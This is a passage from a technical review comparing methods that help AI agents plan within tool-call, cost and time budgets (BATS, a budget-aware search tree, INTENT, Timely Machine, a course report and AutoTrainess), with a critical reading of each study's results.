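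Extrapolating from a measured rate also works well when costs are steady. In Warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the agents with a formula that assumes spending will continue at its average rate so far. The agents usually predicted storage use better, but the formula was often at least as good at predicting total cost. A training job repeats nearly the same step thousands of times, so such a formula should work even better there.

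Errors in forecasting the agent's own work would then matter much less. Suppose an agent plans a three-hour job and 15 minutes of its own work. If a trial predicts the job's length to within 10% and the agent's own work takes 2.9 times as long as expected, the plan overruns by up to about 47 minutes. If the agent guesses the job's length without a trial and is too low by the same factor, the job alone takes 8.7 hours.

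It is still unclear whether agents will run a timed trial before launching a long job. In the published PostTrainBench run, Opus 4.5 had a working timer but still launched a first job that was far too long to finish. A scaffold could require the trial, which would help agents that can estimate how long a job will take but don't do so unprompted.

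## Agents designed or trained to manage a budget

A scaffold that requires a timed trial would make one budget decision for the model. Several research groups have built software that manages much of the budget, and others have trained the model itself to finish on time.

A system that plans, checks its answer and retries usually beats a plain agent that stops after one attempt, because it does more work. A fairer comparison gives the plain agent the same total budget, for example by running it repeatedly until the budget is used up and taking its most common answer.

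### BATS: continue or pivot

BATS, from Liu, Wang and colleagues, adds planning and checking to their Budget Tracker's running count of searches and page visits. It works as follows:

1. The agent sorts the clues in a question into those that can suggest candidate answers and those that can only check one. Starting from a checking clue is sometimes a shortcut, but it can also use up searches without getting anywhere.
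2. It writes a plan as a tree of subtasks. After each round it adds branches, marks steps as done or failed, and adjusts how widely it explores to the number of calls left. Failed steps stay in the plan so that the agent doesn't repeat them.
3. When the agent proposes an answer, the model checks it against every clue and labels each one as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to confirm so far.
4. If every clue fits, the answer counts as a success. If some clues are unconfirmed but the line of enquiry looks promising and enough budget remains, the agent continues. If a clue contradicts the answer, or too little budget remains to pursue it, the agent pivots to another line.
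5. After a decision to continue or pivot, a short summary replaces the full history.
6. The run ends when either allowance runs out, and a language model picks the best of the verified answers.

The pivot rule makes most sense in the middle of a run. An agent with three searches left probably can't finish a new line of enquiry either, so it should submit its best answer.

BATS limits only tool calls, so its extra planning and checking could cost a lot in model fees without breaking the budget. To account for this, the researchers calculate a total cost for each question after the run:

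total cost = token fees + Σ cᵢPᵢ

Here cᵢ is the number of calls to tool i and Pᵢ is the price of one call. Token fees use the provider's prices, including the discount for repeated text.

With 100 uses of each tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved these accuracies:

| Version | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 12.6% | 31.5% | 20.5% |
| BATS, stopping at the first verified answer | 18.7% | 39.1% | 23.0% |
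| BATS, using the whole budget | 24.6% | 46.0% | 27.0% |

At least about half of the gain comes from the last row, where the software starts new attempts even after the model has verified an answer. The tracker alone accounts for only one or two points. Most of the improvement therefore comes from planning, checking and these extra attempts, which don't depend on the model's awareness of its budget.

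The plain agent in this table usually stopped long before using up its allowance, so the comparison isn't between equal amounts of work. On 200 BrowseComp questions, Liu, Wang and colleagues also ran the plain agent repeatedly until its allowance was gone and took the most common answer. BATS was more accurate at every budget level, at a similar or lower total cost. But voting makes fairly weak use of the extra runs when the agent finds the right answer only about one time in eight, so some of the advantage may come from BATS's better way of choosing among its answers.

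### A search tree that narrows as the budget runs out

In BATS, the model reads the remaining budget and decides how to respond. Li, Deng and colleagues' Budget-Aware Value Tree keeps several partial lines of work as branches of a tree, and software chooses which branch to extend next using a formula that includes the remaining budget. The model proposes the next step on that branch, then scores the result in a separate call.

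Models tend to overrate their own work, so the scoring prompt covers only how much the latest step added. If a branch had value V and the step added Δ, its new value is V + Δ, kept within a fixed range. If the new value is above a set threshold, the model answers from that branch. If the branch improved but is still below the threshold, the model extends it, and if it did not improve, the model is prompted to try something different.

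The software then calculates r, the share of the budget left. If 40% of the tool calls and 30% of the tokens remain, r is 0.3, the smaller of the two. A branch with value V gets the weight:

w = V^(1/r)

The chance of extending a branch is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. For two branches with values 0.8 and 0.6, the chances are:

| Budget left | Exponent (1/r) | Chance of extending the 0.8 branch | Chance of extending the 0.6 branch |
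|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 57% | 43% |
| 50% | 2 | 64% | 36% |
| 25% | 4 | 76% | 24% |
| 10% | 10 | 95% | 5% |

The software explores both branches almost equally early in the run and nearly always extends the better one near the end. Once the first answer appears, it also averages each branch's value with the values of the steps that followed from it, which raises the value of branches that led to useful steps. The search continues until the budget runs out, and the software returns the answer with the highest value.

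The researchers tested the system on four sets of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. For comparison, they ran the plain agent repeatedly within the same budget and took a majority vote of its answers. With five tool calls, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B answered 33.8% of questions exactly right with the tree and 19.4% without it. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 38.6% with the tree and 28.9% without it.

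Li, Deng and colleagues emphasise that the tree with five calls beats the baseline with 20. For GPT-OSS-20B the margin is 0.4 points (33.8% to 33.4%), which is effectively a tie. For the Qwen3 model it is a more convincing 9.3 points.

The comparison may also favour the tree. The token limit counts only text that the model writes, so rereading a branch's history to score each step uses none of the tree's budget. The software also forces the tree to answer when its budget is nearly gone, while the baseline votes only among runs that finished. At 2,000 tokens, a reasoning model may not finish many runs.

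The ablation is more informative about the budget formula. With GPT-OSS-20B and ten tool calls, the baseline scored 26.8%. A tree that chose branches at random scored 21.5%, because it spread a small budget over too many of them. Adding the step scores raised this to 30.9%, and adding the budget exponent raised it to 38.8%. The exponent's average gain of 7.9 points includes gains of 14.8 points on one question set and 2.8 on another.

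This is good evidence that knowing the remaining budget can be valuable when a sensible rule uses that information. It doesn't show whether a model would have used the same number equally well, because the model receives a budget hint only once, when it writes its initial plan.

The system also comes with a mathematical guarantee that it will reach an answer with high probability if the budget is large enough. The proof assumes that some path exists on which every step makes at least a minimum amount of progress. If that path needs K steps and the software picks its next step with probability at least p each time, the number of steps M that keeps the chance of failure below ε is:

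M ≥ (1/p) × (K + √(2K ln(1/ε)) + 2 ln(1/ε))

With K = 5, p = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, this comes to about 330 steps, far more than the 5 to 20 tool calls in the experiments. The guarantee also covers only reaching an answer the model rates highly, and that answer may be wrong.

### INTENT: checking each purchase against the whole plan

INTENT, from Liu, Tian and colleagues, decides whether an agent may make its next paid tool call. The software could enforce a hard limit simply by blocking any call that costs more than the money left. But the agent might then spend most of its budget on an early step and have too little for the rest. INTENT tries to prevent this by estimating the cost of the agent's whole plan before each purchase:

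1. The agent proposes a call and gives its reasoning.
2. The software lets the agent carry on against a simulator, a language model trained on records of past tool use. It makes every simulated call succeed until the agent reaches an answer. This produces the list of calls that the agent currently intends to make.
3. A predictor estimates the chance that each real call will give the agent what it wants. The software divides the price of each call by this chance to allow for retries.
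4. The software permits the proposed call if the agent can afford it now and the adjusted total, multiplied by a risk factor γ, fits within the remaining budget.
5. Otherwise it blocks the call and shows the agent the simulated plan with the estimated chances, so that the agent can find a cheaper route.

Suppose the agent has 50 units left and plans a search that uses 10 and a data service that uses 20. If their chances of success are 50% and 80%, the adjusted total is 10/0.5 + 20/0.8 = 45, so with γ = 1 the search can go ahead. If the search has only a 25% chance of success, the total is 65 and the software blocks the search, even though it would use only 10 of the 50 units.

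The simulated calls always succeed because a realistic simulation can send the agent into a long series of retries, which makes the estimated total vary a lot between simulations. The researchers also tested a simpler version that used one realistic simulation.

Each of their 765 tasks had a budget of 50 units and about 20 relevant tools, with random prices between 5 and 50. The table gives the share of tasks solved, and the tokens used as a multiple of what an agent with no cost information used:

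| Method | Solved, GPT-4.1 mini | Solved, GPT-5 nano | Tokens, GPT-4.1 mini | Tokens, GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and spending in the prompt | 30.9% | 48.5% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Depth-first search within the limit | 44.9% | 57.2% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| BATS | 53.0% | 52.8% | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| One realistic simulation | 58.9% | 71.4% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 76.0% | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Every method except the first blocked overspending, so none of those methods exceeded the budget. Even the simplest of them had a success rate 9 to 14 points higher than giving the model the numbers and trusting it to comply. INTENT's forecasting added about another 19 points over depth-first search.

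The agents have equal budgets only for tool spending. INTENT used about three times as many tokens as the agent that saw prices in its prompt, which would matter if model fees counted too. The random prices also make the problem easier than it would be in a real market, because a cheap tool is as likely to be good as an expensive one, so a careful planner can often find a cheap substitute.

With GPT-5 nano, BATS performed worse on these tasks than simple depth-first search, despite using about five times as many tokens. A budget system that works well for web searches of roughly equal price may do much worse when prices vary tenfold.

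### Training a model to finish on time

The systems above leave the model's weights alone. *Timely Machine* describes the opposite approach, in which the model itself learns to pace its work. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in two stages. It first learned from a million example solutions that a larger model wrote under various time limits, with a timer it could call. It then practised with reinforcement learning (repeated attempts with a numerical reward for each) under this rule:

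- A late response earns 0.
- A wrong answer on time earns a small fixed reward.
- A correct answer on time earns that fixed reward, a reward for accuracy, and a bonus λ sin(πt / 2T), where t is the time used and T is the limit.

The bonus encourages the model to use more of its time but to leave a small reserve for wrapping up. A correct answer earns 71% of the bonus at half the limit, 95% at 80% of the limit, and 99.7% at 95%. After 80% of the time, the model can gain at most another 5% of the bonus by continuing, and it loses everything if it overruns.

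During training, the researchers also multiplied the reported generation time by varying factors to imitate faster and slower hardware. Otherwise, a model might learn that a given number of tokens always takes the same number of seconds.

The hardest test set the limit at 0.75 times the duration of an earlier run without a limit. For one mathematics question this was 5.31 seconds. These are the shares of responses that finished on time:

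| Training | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (science) | MATH (school competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| Examples only | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Examples, then a reward for correct answers | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Examples, then the timed reward | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the examples. The timed reward added 6.7 points on AIME, 4 on GPQA and nothing on MATH. All the AIME percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a set of 30 questions. The AIME gain may therefore be just two questions.

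The trained model was still late on nearly half of the questions under this limit, but its accuracy rose from 26.7% to 33.3% on AIME and from 42% to 52% on MATH. Its reasoning also grew longer as the limit increased, while the length of the untrained models' reasoning hardly changed.

*Timely Machine* also tests the model on four small prediction tasks, such as classifying leaves. The trained model scored 93.9% on leaves, compared with 32.0% for the original model, and beat much larger models on all four tasks. These results are probably weak evidence of better time management, because the first training stage included 500,000 data-science examples. Extra time barely helped any model on these tasks, since the first few rounds of code mostly determined the score.

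The text adventure results have a similar problem. All four games in the main test were also among the 16 used for training, so the scores don't show whether the skill carries over to a new game.

### How a reward for correct answers can erode pacing

The third row of the table above shows that ordinary training for correct answers removed some or all of the improvement the model had gained by learning to keep time from examples. Singh's *Interoception*, a 2026 Stanford University course report, documents the same effect in much more detail. It is a student project with one model, one task and one training run per setting, so it deserves less weight than a larger study.

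The task was Countdown, in which the model combines several numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, had a budget of 1 to 40 seconds. It reasoned in chunks of up to 128 tokens, and after each chunk the prompt showed the elapsed and remaining time. The clock was simulated at about 35 milliseconds per token, so a full chunk took about 4.5 seconds.

Singh measured pacing by the correlation between the budget and the time at which the model answered. A correlation of 1 means that answer times rise in step with the budget, and 0 means that the budget makes no difference. These are the results on 498 new problems:

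| Reward during training | Correct | Gave an answer | Correlation with budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Correct answers only | 55% | 58% | −0.01 |
| Correct answers, worth less when late | 41% | 78% | 0.16 |
| Correct answers + 0.15 × time score | 50% | 58% | −0.06 |
| Correct answers + 0.30 × time score | 17% | 100% | 0.90 |

The untrained model paced itself well when it could see the remaining time. After training that rewarded only correct answers, it solved many more problems but ignored the remaining time, and its answers took about 4.3 times the budget on average. This happened because more thinking on a search problem can only help the model find the answer, and nothing in the reward discouraged it.

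Other attempts to get both skills also failed. One first trained the model to pace itself, then rewarded correct answers while penalizing drift from the model that had learned pacing. At every penalty strength, accuracy rose to between 25% and 35% and the correlation fell to about zero.

The accuracies in this table don't show how the models would compare under a hard limit, because Singh deliberately didn't cut off late answers. If late answers counted as wrong, the model with 55% accuracy would score lower, perhaps much lower. The penalty for lateness was also mild, since a correct answer at twice the budget kept half its value. *Timely Machine* gave no credit for such an answer, and its model didn't lose pacing, though its task and model also differed.

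The run with a time score of 0.30 may have learned good pacing by chance. It earned at most 0.17 + 0.30 = 0.47 per problem on average, while the policy that solved 50% of problems would have earned at least 0.50 under the same reward, even with no credit for time. Training therefore settled on the policy with the lower reward, and another run might have ended up ignoring the time remaining. It takes more than one run to separate the effect of the reward from chance.

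The untrained model was also prompted to answer when it was nearly out of time, so its pacing may be partly due to that instruction and not only to the information about time remaining.

Still, the two studies together make it plausible that capable models sometimes ignore a clock because developers train them heavily to give correct answers. More capable models don't always keep time worse, though, since GPT-6 Astra kept time far better than the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol in the AgentTime experiments. It is unclear how OpenAI achieved this.

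### AutoTrainess: a ten-hour workflow without a clock

The most relevant design for research evaluations comes from *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which gives agents written workflows and scripts for PostTrainBench. The workflows cover planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and logging. Agents must also use one standard training framework instead of writing their own.

Both groups of agents had the same ten-hour limit and one H20, a less powerful GPU than the H100 in the original benchmark:

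| Agent | Without the workflows | With the workflows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.21% | 26.94% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.71% | 23.35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.13% | 19.58% |

Yu and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between repeated runs. If the benchmark average varies by 2.5 points, as Rank and colleagues found for one agent, the difference between two single passes has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. GPT-5.4's gain of 3.73 points in Codex could then easily be due to chance. But all three agents improved, and their average gain of 4.9 points is about 2.4 standard errors, so the workflows probably help.

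The printed instructions contain no clock or countdown, though the agent may still have had the benchmark's own timer. Several instructions do affect how the agent uses its time:

- The agent must not stop for any reason unless the task sets an explicit target score and the agent reaches it.
- It should normally try a short training run before a long one.
- It can evaluate on a subset of questions, but needs at least 32 questions or 5% of the test, whichever is larger, before it compares two models.
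- It must keep the folder for the final model for its current submission.

Any of these could have raised the scores. The ban on stopping is an obvious candidate, because agents in PostTrainBench often finish hours early. But we don't know how long the agents ran without the workflows, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from working longer.

Yu and colleagues removed the workflows one at a time, using GPT-5.4 in Codex on the seven tasks with one of the base models. With all the workflows, the agent scored 32.6%. Without the training workflow, which contains the advice about short trial runs, it scored 20.2%, lower than the 26.7% it scored with no workflows. The training workflow also fixes the framework and the format of the saved model, so the drop may not be due to the advice about trial runs.

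The instructions for saving work tell the agent to export each newly trained model to the final folder and then evaluate it there. If time runs out in between, the evaluators grade a model that the agent hasn't tested. That model could easily be worse than an earlier one, because only 7 of the 111 rounds of training and evaluation with the full set produced an improvement that the agent kept. An agent that knew it had 20 minutes left could put its best earlier model back and stop, but one that must keep going and doesn't check the time may be cut off before restoring it.

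It would be safer to export each new model to a temporary folder, evaluate it there, and have a script replace the submission only if the score improves. The agent would then always have its best tested model as its submission, and would need a time-remaining signal only to decide what to try next.

The agents' work changed over the ten hours even though the workflows had no countdown. They planned from tests of the original model only in the first two hours, created the most new training data between the second and sixth hours, and ran the full benchmark more often near the end. This may reflect the natural order of the work. They trained further from an earlier version 322 times and restarted from the base model only 133 times. The researchers link this to the limited time, since continuing from an earlier version takes much less time than restarting.

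### From minutes to hours

These designs differ in how much they leave to the model:

| Design | Budget in the tests | What software controls | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATS | Up to 100 uses of each tool | Counting calls, starting new attempts, ending the run | What to search for, when to continue or pivot |
| Budget-Aware Value Tree | 5 to 20 tool calls | Which branch to extend, when to force an answer | The next step and its score |
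| INTENT | 50 units of money | Whether each purchase goes ahead | The plan and each proposed purchase |
| *Timely Machine* | Seconds for questions, a few rounds of code for prediction tasks | The timer and the deadline | How long to think, when to check the time |
| AutoTrainess | Ten hours | Scripts for training and evaluation | Nearly all pacing |

Anthropic's task budgets fall near the bottom of this range, because the software supplies the countdown and the model does all of the pacing.

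Software rules seem more likely than trained pacing to carry over to research runs because they don't depend on the model's sense of time, but they would need changes. The tree's formula ignores how much of the budget each step uses, which is reasonable when every step is one search. Suppose three of ten hours remain, the branch with value 0.8 needs a five-hour job next, and the branch with value 0.6 needs a one-hour job. The formula would choose the five-hour job about 72% of the time, although it can't finish in time. The software should first exclude jobs that don't fit, as INTENT does with purchases, and apply the formula to the rest.

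INTENT's rule would be too cautious about training jobs that fail early, because it assumes a failed attempt uses as much of the budget as a successful one. A paid search costs the same whether it works or not, but a training job with a bug often crashes in the first few minutes. If a two-hour job fails half the time, always within five minutes, the agent should expect one failure on average before it succeeds, for a total of about 2 hours 5 minutes. INTENT's rule would allow four hours. That would be right if the job failed only at the end, for example by producing a useless model.

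Training a model on long runs would be much harder. *Timely Machine* used eight attempts per problem and apparently 16 problems per batch, so each update required about 128 attempts. If every attempt were a ten-hour research run on one GPU, one update would take 1,280 GPU-hours, or $3,200 to $3,840 at the prices Rank and colleagues give. Developers would have to train on short or simulated tasks and hope that the skill transfers to long ones. That may not work well, since budget estimation transferred poorly between environments in Lin and colleagues' results.

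Waiting also takes up a larger share of long runs. For tasks where tools take up most of the time, *Timely Machine* approximates the number of rounds as the time budget divided by the time per tool call. An agent with ten hours and two-hour training jobs gets about five rounds, however fast it writes. In the text games, an 8-billion-parameter model beat larger ones when tools responded instantly, because it could take more turns, but a 32-billion-parameter model did best when each call took about 50 seconds. In a research run, choosing the right experiment should therefore matter much more than thinking quickly.

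An agent can choose better by first running a short trial, which is worthwhile if the chance that it changes the agent's decision, multiplied by the benefit of the change, exceeds the value of the time it takes. The agent in the earlier example has a saved model that scores 30 and a planned job that would score 40 but has a 34% chance of not finishing. Suppose that a five-minute trial reveals whether the job fits in the remaining time, and that a smaller job would score 37. Launching the planned job without the trial yields an average of 36.6 points. With the trial, the agent can expect 0.66 × 40 + 0.34 × 37 = 39.0. The trial gains 2.4 points for about 2% of the remaining time, and a scaffold could run it before every long job without asking the model to judge whether it is worthwhile.
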